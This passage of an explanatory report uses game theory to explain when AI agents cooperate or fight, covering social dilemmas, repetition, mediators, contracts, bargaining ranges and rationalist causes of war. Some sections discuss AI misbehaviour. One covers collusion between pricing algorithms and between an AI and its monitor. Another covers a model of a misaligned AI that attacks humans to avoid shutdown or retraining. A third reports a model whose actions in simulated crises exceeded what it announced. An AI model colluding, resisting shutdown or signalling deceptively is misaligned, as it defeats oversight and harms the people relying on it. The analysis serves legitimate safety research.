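# Why AI agents cooperate or fight, and how outside conditions change which they do

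## What cooperation and conflict mean in game theory

AI agents are computer systems that pursue a goal over many steps, usually on behalf of a person or a company and with little supervision. As their number grows, agents working for different people come to depend on the same services, and one agent's use may leave too little for another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe a simple case. Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service that can answer only so many at a time. An assistant can send requests as fast as possible, which gets its own user's work done sooner, or it can hold back. If too many assistants send requests rapidly, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants do not know one another and have no way to agree on fair shares, and requests go out too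 fast for users to approve each one. In a similar case that has already happened, programs collecting training data for language models sent so much traffic to some small code-hosting sites that the sites went offline, although nobody had meant to attack them.

The service is easy to operate, but it is hard to decide how much to take when the result depends on what the others take. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, provides terms for describing them.

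### Agents, payoffs and rationality

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a system that works in a loop. It plans how to make progress, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. By this description, a chess engine is an agent, but a language model that answers one question and stops is not. Most agents in recent experiments are built around a large language model, which lets them take on tasks of almost any kind. Game theorists use the word more loosely, for anything that selects actions according to a strategy, so a few lines of code can count. Verbs like "prefer" and "demand" describe how such systems behave and imply nothing about what they feel or intend.

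In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number measuring how much the player wants the outcome of that combination. A rational player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the action's average payoff across everything the other players might do, weighted by how likely each possibility is.

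This definition doesn't require selfishness. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two charitable funds that have equal sums to give away and keep nothing for themselves. Each fund counts a dollar spent against global warming as worth 2, whoever spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets as worth 3. Neither cares about the other's streets. For every dollar each fund spends, each gets 4 if both give to the climate and 3 if both clean their streets. If only one gives to the climate, that fund gets 2 and the other gets 5. So each fund does better by cleaning its own streets, whatever the other does, but when both do this, each ends up with less of what it values than if both had given to the climate.

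Real AI systems may not be rational in this sense. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, warns that some may follow a messy set of rules of thumb that no payoff table describes well.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The two funds are in a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory. The shared service is another example when only two agents, A and B, use it. The table lists A's payoff first.

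| | B holds back | B takes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A takes heavily** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is cooperation, which means accepting some loss or risk to oneself in a way that leaves the group better off. Taking heavily is defection. If B holds back, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B takes heavily, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so what A expects B to do makes no difference. Game theorists say that defection dominates. B faces the same payoffs, so two rational agents both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

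A needs to know only its own payoffs to follow this argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out. A promise to hold back does not help, because an agent that makes one still gains by breaking it. The argument covers only a single play, and agents that expect to meet again face different incentives. It also assumes that A's choice carries no information about B's, which is doubtful when both are copies of one model.

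Mutual defection here is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. An agent that switches to cooperation while the other keeps defecting drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either agent can move from 3 to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium can be the worst outcome for the group. It also isn't always a good forecast of how people will play. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one.

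The incentive to defect can grow with the number of players. In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues use, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it to a common pot, which is doubled and split equally among all players. Everyone ends with 2 units if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. A contributed unit returns half a unit to its contributor when there are four players, but less than a hundredth when there are 256, even though the gain to the whole group is the same. Social dilemmas are games, such as this one and the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating even though all do better if all cooperate.

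Agents with nearly the same goal can still reach an outcome that is bad for all of them, as an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the weaker one, or 2 if they tie. When both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 plus the bonus, or 10. The other agent then does best by dropping to 5, and the undercutting continues until both choose 0 and get 2 each, which is the only equilibrium. A bonus of 4 is large on a scale of 7, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that adding more quality levels can bring the agents as close to perfect agreement as one likes without preventing the collapse. So giving every agent good aims does not by itself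 guarantee a good result for the group.

### The stag hunt and chicken

Some failures of cooperation have a different structure, as in the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, neither hunter gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, because the stag is worth more than the hare. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, so each hunter's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. Hunting stag is worth 4*p* to A if B joins in with probability *p*, and the hare is worth 3 for certain, so A should hunt stag only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to join in. At even odds, a rational hunter takes the hare. Two AI agents would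 face the same choice if they could cut their traffic by filling a shared store of answers that is useless unless both contribute. Each would contribute if it were sure the other would.

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

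Each driver's best reply is to drive on if the other swerves and to swerve if the other drives on. That gives two equilibria, each with one winner. The players' demands are incompatible, since each wants the other to give way, and if neither does, both get the worst outcome. In a third equilibrium, each driver chooses at random. With these payoffs, each drives on half the time, and they crash in one game out of four. In Clifton's version, each driver loses 10 in a crash and a driver who swerves alone loses 1, so each drives on one time in ten and they crash one time in a hundred. Making the crash worse leads drivers to swerve more often, but they still sometimes crash.

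The remedies therefore differ. Believable reassurance is enough for cooperation in the stag hunt, but in chicken, a driver who reassures the other that he will swerve loses, because the other can then safely drive straight.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) sorts the three games by two motives for defecting, and counts all three as social dilemmas, a wider use of the term than the one above. Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Fear is what it saves by defecting against a defector. The prisoner's dilemma has both: 5 − 3 = 2 for greed and 1 − 0 = 1 for fear. The stag hunt has only fear, and chicken has only greed. The distinction matters for a shared service because a fix may remove one motive and leave the other. Suppose the operator fines an agent 3 points whenever it alone takes heavily.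 The 5 in the first table becomes a 2, which removes greed but not fear, so the agents now face a stag hunt in which they hold back only if they trust each other. If the operator fines every heavy user 3 points, the 1 also becomes −2, and holding back is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

The game the agents are playing depends on what happens when the service is overloaded. If it only slows down, so that a heavy user still gets more than a restrained one, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If one more heavy user would bring the whole service down, an agent that expects others to take heavily does better to stay out, as in chicken. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a many-player game related to chicken, in which several agents decide at each step, without communicating, whether to request a unit from a supply of fixed capacity. If all of them ask, they overload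 the supply, and if none asks, it goes unused.

### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

All three games are mixed-motive settings, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. They lie between settings where all players want exactly the same thing and settings where one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. Most dealings between people are mixed-motive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* gives the example of people fishing from one lake to feed their families. They all want fish to remain next year, but each also wants a large catch today.

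Costly conflict is an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached. Examples are the crash in chicken and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gets 1 but would have got 3 if both had cooperated. Exploitation, where A gets 5 and B gets 0, is bad for B but is not costly conflict, because every other outcome is worse for A. A group can therefore eliminate one of these problems and still have the other. Costly conflict cannot occur in a game of pure opposition, because any change that helps one side hurts the other.

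*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "conflict" for any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also things nobody would call a fight, such as an overfished lake. The paper gives the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many assistants do the same, restaurants turn diners away and then stand half empty.

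Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict from miscoordination, in which agents share a goal but fail to reach it because their actions are incompatible. They tested this with two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. They trained one to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Together they failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers had taught the models opposite rules, the result shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Neither model had anything to gain from blocking the vehicle. A common rule or brief communication would have solved the problem, but neither removes the incentive to defect in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

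Calling an outcome cooperative means only that it is good for the players, and it may still be bad for others. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms outsiders. For two competing sellers, "cooperating" means keeping prices high and "defecting" means undercutting, so customers are better off when the sellers defect. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms in 2017, investigators found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing sellers. Pricing software can end up colluding without being instructed to, if it learns that high prices are more profitable. Collusion is also a concern for safety methods that use one AI system to check another, because they stop working if the two act together. Even the story behind the prisoner's dilemma involves collusion, since the prisoners have robbed a bank and "cooperate" by staying silent to get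 off lightly.

Researchers have proposed four explanations of how AI agents will behave in mixed-motive settings. The first is that cooperation benefits agents, so capable ones will end up cooperating. The second is that rational agents can still be driven to fight. The third is that agents act on habits fixed in training, with little calculation. The fourth is that selection shapes behaviour, because agents that score well are copied and those that do not are dropped. The explanations differ on whether agents respond when incentives change, whether openness and greater capability lead to peace, how scarcity and deadlines alter behaviour, and which kinds of behaviour survive over many generations.

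## The case that rational agents will cooperate

The case that capable agents will end up cooperating relies on self-interest and doesn't require them to care about one another. Agents that share a service or trade with each other usually meet again, so one that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may be worse off for it later. Fighting also destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, which gives both a reason to settle. Where these incentives are too weak, institutions such as courts can strengthen them.

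### The value of future rounds

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, they play another with probability δ, the continuation probability. B follows a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until A defects once and always defects after that.

If A always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round that takes place. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. A's expected total is

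3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

If A defects at once, it gets 5 in the first round. B then defects for good, A's best reply is to defect as well, and A gets 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ), where δ is the continuation probability. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting once (5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for exploiting a partner and for mutual defection (5 − 1). If exploiting a partner yielded 4 instead of 5, the threshold would be 1/3.

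When both agents follow grim trigger and δ is at least 1/2, neither gains by changing its strategy, so lasting cooperation is an equilibrium. The threat to defect forever is also credible, because once someone has defected, each agent expects the other to keep defecting, and its best reply is to defect too. Game theorists call such an equilibrium subgame perfect, meaning that no player would gain by changing its strategy at any point, even after someone has defected.

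The argument fails if both agents know which round is the last. Suppose it is round 100. Nothing they do in that round can affect a later one, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even a known upper limit on the number of rounds has this effect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to make cooperation rational for AI agents, therefore calls it crucial that players do not know when the repetition ends.

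Grim trigger is only one possible strategy, and an agent rarely knows which one its partner is using. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1980) looked for strategies that do well against many different opponents. He invited game theorists from several disciplines to submit computer programs, received fourteen, and added one that chose its moves at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Tesfatsion (2003), in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*, reports that Axelrod ran the whole tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance.

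The winner, tit-for-tat, was also the simplest program. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points per match, compared with the 600 each program gets when both cooperate throughout. It would have come last if Axelrod had counted matches won, because it defects only after its opponent has and so can never outscore an opponent. The runner-up averaged 500 points and outscored eleven of its opponents.

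Tit-for-tat won because it scored close to 600 points against every other cooperative program and limited its losses against the rest. The eight highest-scoring programs were the ones that did not defect first, at least until the last few rounds. They cooperated for nearly all of a fixed-length match, even though backward reasoning from the last round implies defecting in every round. Programs that tried to exploit others often ended up in long runs of mutual defection. Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's second tournament, whose 62 entrants all knew the results of the first.

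The result depends on who else is playing. Among programs that always defect, tit-for-tat would lose a point in the first round of each match and never recover it. It is also easier to exploit than grim trigger, because it cooperates again once the other player does. An agent can alternate between defecting and cooperating, earning 5 and 0 points in alternate rounds. With the payoffs used here, steady cooperation beats this pattern only if δ is at least 2/3. And if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3.

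A family of results called the folk theorem describes the outcomes that agents can sustain when they play a game repeatedly. As Conitzer and Oesterheld explain, agents that care enough about the future can sustain almost any payoffs the game allows, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others worked against it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. The agents can therefore sustain full cooperation, which gives them 3 each, but also an arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects every other round. A then averages 4 and B averages 1.5, which B accepts because its alternative is 1.

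### Why fighting wastes value

Agents have a reason to avoid conflict even if they will never meet again. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, such as a block of computing time, and either can try to seize it by force. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each would lose 15 by fighting, whether it won the prize or not. The expected value of fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 for A and 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25 for B. Together they can expect 70 from fighting, which is 30 less than the prize is worth.

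A prefers a deal to war if it gets more than 45. B prefers a deal to war if it gets more than 25, which leaves A less than 75. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is therefore better than war for both. This is the bargaining range, and its width of 30 equals the total that A and B would lose by fighting.

A change in strength shifts the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting, but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, fighting is worth 75 to A and −5 to B, so B would rather give up the whole prize than fight. A gets more, but still has no reason to attack. The damage a fight does to each side matters more. If that damage were only 1, the original range would shrink to between 59 and 61, and a small error in estimating each side's chance of winning could lead one side to demand more than the other would accept.

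Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this argument to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems. In their example, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side therefore expects 40% from fighting, and peace would preserve the other 20% for them to divide. They add that the weaker side can increase the expected losses from war by threatening to destroy its own resources, as retreating armies burn their crops. Humans could, for instance, build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Using it would hurt AI systems badly, but people could still do most of their ordinary computing on other hardware.

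The example assumes that both sides know the odds and the costs, that they can divide the prize, and that a deal will hold. Without the last assumption, both sides face the prisoner's dilemma again, since each may gain by breaking its word after the other has kept it.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Institutions can make agreements hold even between agents that meet only once. Tewolde and colleagues compare repeated interaction with three institutions: reputation systems, mediators and contracts. All three leave agents free to defect and add no money or other value from outside.

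A reputation system can sustain cooperation in the same way as repetition, even when agents keep changing partners. Each agent can see how its current partner treated others, as in an online marketplace with public reviews. If every later partner learns that an agent cheated, the cheater gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, because those partners defect against it. These are the same payoffs as under grim trigger, so cooperation again requires a continuation probability of at least 1/2.

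An agent's past defections can be hard to interpret. If B has defected against C, B may be a cheat or may have been punishing C for cheating someone else. A new partner can tell which only if it also sees C's record, and perhaps those of C's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues analyse a rule under which every agent starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Agents cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the others, so an agent can punish a cheat without losing its own good standing.

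A mediator is a third party that agents can choose to let decide for them. It announces in advance that it will cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defect on behalf of the delegating agent if only one does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the option to delegate adds one row and one column to the payoff table.

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
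| **A cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates to the mediator, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. Delegating is never worse for A than choosing its own action, whatever B does. Both agents must trust the mediator to follow its plan, but it doesn't need the power to punish them, and they don't need to play again. A navigation service that plans routes for many drivers at once works similarly for those who choose to use it.

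A contract changes the payoffs by moving money or other value between the players. Suppose A and B agree that if one defects while the other cooperates, the defector pays the cooperator 3. The defector's 5 becomes 2, and the cooperator's 0 becomes 3. Cooperating now gives an agent 3 whatever the other does, while defecting gives 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if it defects. If both cooperate, nobody pays. Unlike the operator's fine on a lone heavy user, which left the agents in a stag hunt, this payment also compensates an agent whose partner defects.

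Contracts need someone to enforce them, something that both sides value and can transfer, and both sides' consent. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unilateral promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The contract must not take effect until everyone has accepted it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem that covers repetition and all three institutions. It applies to any equilibrium of a game where some other combination of actions would give every player more, as mutual cooperation would for players who both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. The players can then obtain the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium if they have a mediator or can sign contracts. Repetition, or a reputation system that shows full histories, also makes this possible if the probability that play continues is high enough.

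In each case, the proof uses the idea behind grim trigger. Everyone does their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. Because that is an equilibrium, no player gains by failing to carry out the threat. If agents can see only their partners' own records, or only the last few rounds, a weaker form of the theorem holds, which may rely on threats nobody would want to carry out. In principle, the theorem applies equally to all four mechanisms, but the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated far more under some than under others.

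Defection remains the better choice in a single prisoner's dilemma even if the players make promises, one player commits to an action before the other moves, or an adviser recommends an action to each. To change this, a remedy has to make how an agent is treated depend on what that agent does. Mediators and contracts do this, and programs that can read each other's code might too.

### Legal rights for AI systems

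Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose using such institutions to prevent a war between humans and AI systems. They consider future systems that are about as capable as people and misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans do not want. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. The owner of a misaligned system has good reason to shut it down or retrain it, and a system that expects this has reason to strike first.

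Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Their payoffs are 1,000 times the ones used in this report. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Threatening to punish the AI does not deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

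They argue that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would not be enough either. In one version of their model, humans still exploit the AI but treat it less harshly, so there is peace because the AI gets 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by fighting. But this depends on the exact numbers. If humans got 3,999 from a one-sided attack instead of 5,000, giving up the 1,000 needed to keep the AI obedient would leave them with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. Humans would also always gain by taking the right away later, and the AI would know this.

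Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A mutual promise not to attack would be worthless as a contract, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary trades, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Without enforcement, each trade is a prisoner's dilemma: a side gets 5 if only it cheats, 3 if both keep the bargain, 1 if both cheat and 0 if only the other side cheats. With enforcement, both sides do best by keeping the bargain, and each gains 3. An attack gains 5,000 but ends all trade, so Salib and Goldstein calculate that after 1,667 trades a side has gained more from peace than it would have from attacking.

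That calculation understates how much future trade is needed to keep the peace. An agent deciding whether to attack compares the 5,000 with the value of future trade only, since it keeps its past gains either way. At 3 per trade, it must always expect about 1,667 more trades. If each trade might be the last, the chance of that must be no higher than 0.06%, a continuation probability of at least 0.9994. If the chance is higher, the expected value of future trade stays below 5,000 however long trade might last. Salib and Goldstein, who leave such discounting out of their model, suggest instead that it would only raise the number of trades needed. If each trade were worth 300 instead of 3, a continuation probability of 0.94 would be enough.

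The proposal also requires humans to have something to sell. AI systems might buy resources from people, but that reason for peace would end once they had bought them. For the long run, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system could earn 100 from an hour of research and would need an hour to repair a data centre. If a person will do the repair for 20, the system gains 80 by hiring them, even if it could do the repair better itself.

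Salib and Goldstein accept that this argument has limits. A system with as much time, energy and computing power as it could use would give up nothing by doing the repair itself. If energy were scarce, the energy that keeps people alive might be worth more to the system than their work. And a system powerful enough to win a war with almost no losses would have little to fear from fighting. The proposal is therefore meant for moderately powerful systems, which could do great harm but could also lose.

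Owning property could help AI systems become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the systems' rights, such as a ban on a system improving its own abilities without human oversight. They would also give AI systems no right to copy themselves or keep their activities private. Fines and restrictions become a real threat once a system has property and trade to lose.

One argument for cooperation is that trade promotes peace. A review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people and states, and they do not cover cases where one trading partner might soon be able to do without the other.

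### Many equilibria

The theory shows that rational agents can cooperate but not that they will, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all these arrangements. If B defects in every round whatever A does, A can do no better than defect too. If B ignores the mediator or rejects every contract, A gains nothing by being willing to accept. Tewolde and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out this equilibrium, and Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual attack is still an equilibrium in their model after AI systems receive rights.

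In effect, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each agent's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other. Suppose A and B each choose between grim trigger and always defecting. At a continuation probability of 1/2, cooperating is worthwhile for A only if it is certain that B will cooperate too. At 0.6, A needs to think there is at least a 50% chance that B will cooperate, and at 0.8 only about 14%. A longer future therefore makes cooperation possible, and also makes it worth trying with a partner that may not be trustworthy.

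The same holds for trade between humans and AI systems. If future trade is worth 5,100 to each side, only slightly more than a successful attack, each must be about 91% sure that the other will keep the peace. If it is worth 10,000, each need only be 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting AI systems rights early, while humans could still easily control them. Humans would then be giving something up by not exploiting AI systems, which would show peaceful intent more convincingly than a promise.

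Cooperation can also break down suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which players on a social network hear about defections from their neighbours and may punish the defector. In simulations, as conditions changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation dropped abruptly from everyone to no one.

Even agents that expect to cooperate may disagree about the terms. The folk theorem allows an equal split of the gains, but also one in which A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. In the bargaining example, A would like to get 75 and B would like A to get only 45. If A insists on 70 and B offers at most 50, both would prefer either deal to war. But if neither gives way, they may still fight, and then A can expect only 45 and B only 25.

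## The case that rational agents will sometimes fight

In the bargaining example, fighting costs A and B 30 between them, so both would rather accept any split that gives A between 45 and 75 than fight. Yet people and states do fight over things they could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, says the central puzzle about war is why two sides who know beforehand that a war will be costly don't agree on a settlement instead.

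Fearon argues that several familiar explanations of war fail because they don't show what stops rational parties from finding or keeping a deal that both prefer to fighting. The lack of a world government explains why states are free to fight, but not why they do so when a deal would leave them better off. Nor is it enough that a war can bring a state more than it costs. A expects to gain 45 by fighting, but it would gain more from a deal that gave it 46.

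In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends Fearon's answers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is about as capable as people at most tasks. Clifton assumes such systems are rational and names three ways they could still end up in costly conflict: private information, an inability to commit to peace, and miscoordination. Some preferences, such as spite, make all three more dangerous.

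### Private information

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side does not. Suppose B in the bargaining example is either weak or tough, and only B knows which. A weak B loses 15 by fighting, as before, and expects 25 from a war. A tough B loses only 5 and expects 35. A makes a single offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is tough |
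|---|---|---|
| **35** | B accepts, A gets 65 | B accepts, A gets 65 |
| **25** | B accepts, A gets 75 | B fights, A expects 45 |

By offering 25 instead of 35, A gains 10 if B is weak and loses 20 if B is tough. If A thinks B is weak with probability *q*, the lower offer is better when 10*q* > 20(1 − *q*), or *q* > 2/3. At *q* = 0.8, the lower offer is worth 69 to A on average, and the higher one is worth 65. A therefore offers 25, and in one case out of five B is tough and they fight. That war wastes 20, and both sides would have preferred any split giving A between 45 and 65. A still made no mistake, because its estimate of B was correct and its offer was the best available given what it knew.

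A is less willing to take this gamble if war would hurt it more. If fighting reduced A's payoff by 35 instead of 15, A would have to be at least 80% sure that B was weak before offering 25.

The same trade-off appears in ordinary trading. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built programs that calculate with probabilities. The programs earned the most by making aggressive proposals, which other players often rejected. The language models made more cautious offers. A rejected trade does far less harm than a war, so the result shows only that hard bargaining can be profitable even when it often fails.

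Telling A that it is tough would not help B avoid war. If A offered 35 to every B that said so, a weak B would say it too, to get 35 instead of 25. A therefore learns nothing from the claim and makes the same offer as before. Fearon proves that this holds for any announcement B can make without losing anything, as long as A does not pick its demands at random.

The crisis of July 1914 shows the problem. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders knew Russia would have given the same warning if it were bluffing. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering" from St Petersburg.

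A claim becomes more believable if B backs it with an action that a weak B would be unwilling to take. States mobilise troops, for example, or make public promises that would embarrass their leaders if they backed down. But such signals often convince because they create a real risk of war, which a weak state would be more afraid to run, so they can make war more likely overall. In the example with two types, a tough B also has little reason to send such a signal, because even a convinced A would raise its offer only to 35, which is what B expects from fighting anyway.

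Sometimes a side prefers to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. If Japan had simply announced this, Russia would not have believed it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Russia remained confident in its strength and made no real concessions, so Japan went to war.

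In the bargaining example, if A thinks it would win with probability 0.6 and B thinks that B would win with probability 0.8, A wants at least 45 and B wants at least 65. No split of the 100 can satisfy both, because together they want at least 110. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would make the same estimate, so a disagreement like this must arise because one side knows something the other does not.

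Language models also give misleading signals. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google play out simulated nuclear crises, in which each announced its intentions and then acted. At low levels of escalation, Anthropic's Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At middle levels, it did so only 27% of the time, and 70% of the time it went further than it had announced. An opponent that relied on Claude's early record would have badly underestimated how far it would go. The figures come from only 21 games, so they are weak evidence about other settings, but they show that honesty when little is at stake may not predict honesty later.

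Goldstein (2025), who also supports legal rights for AI systems, argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information problems would be especially likely between people and AI. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do and to predict its actions from its inner workings. The two sides may also draw different conclusions from the same facts.

### Shifting power

Private information does not explain every war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that if uncertainty were the only cause, fighting should end once the two sides had learned enough about each other. But 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and after a few years both sides usually know each other's strength well. Private information also explains Britain's behavior in the 1930s poorly. Britain made concessions while unsure what Hitler wanted,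 and became readier to fight as it grew more certain.

Powell explains such cases by commitment problems, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen when one side is losing strength. Suppose A and B face two prizes, one worth 100 today and one in the future whose value today is 300. A would win a war today with probability 0.6. Later its chance will be only 0.2, because B is growing stronger. A war today decides who gets both prizes and costs each side 15, so A expects

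0.6 × 400 − 15 = 225.

If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most all of today's prize, worth 100. B will later insist on at least 225 of the second prize, because it could expect 0.8 × 300 − 15 = 225 from fighting over it. That leaves at most 75 for A. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 75 = 175 to A, which is less than A can expect from attacking.

B expects only 0.4 × 400 − 15 = 145 from this war. Both sides would do better than by fighting if they could sign a binding agreement that gave A 240 and B 160. But even if A took all of today's prize, B would still have to give it 140 of the future one. When the time came, B would keep 160 if it did, and could expect 225 if it fought. A can see this in advance, so it has no reason to accept B's promise.

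In this example, neither side is hiding anything, and A does not need to think B is hostile. Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once the other state is stronger, even if it has no fear that the other will attack it later.

A slower decline can make peace possible. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B could credibly promise A up to 135 of the second prize. Peace would then be worth up to 235 to A, more than the 225 it expects from war. Peace stops being possible if A's later chance falls below about 0.37. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the rising side's gain in what it can secure by force is larger than the waste from fighting. In the original example, B can secure 145 today and 225 later, a gain of 80, while a war today wastes only 30.

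B could avoid the attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, and Fearon notes that states have sometimes compensated one another in this way. This requires something that one side can reliably hand over. Goldstein expects commitment problems to be common between people and AI systems because AI abilities may grow quickly and in sudden jumps.

A related problem arises when the thing being bargained over is itself a source of strength. States have bargained over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, and AI agents might bargain over computing power. Each concession leaves the weaker side less able to resist the next demand, which gives it a reason to fight before it has lost any ground. But Powell describes a result of Fearon's showing that the two sides can still avoid war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. The stronger side then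 takes a little at a time, and the weaker side is always just willing to give in. War becomes possible when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, would shift the balance sharply.

Keeping the peace can also cost more than fighting. Suppose that A and B must each spend 20 on defences to stop the other from attacking, and that a war would eliminate one of them and so end the need for defences. Peace then costs 40 and war costs 30, so no division of the prize makes both sides prefer peace. Both would be better off disarming, but neither can trust the other to do it. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the United States might have a duty to start the war at the best moment.

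### First-strike advantage

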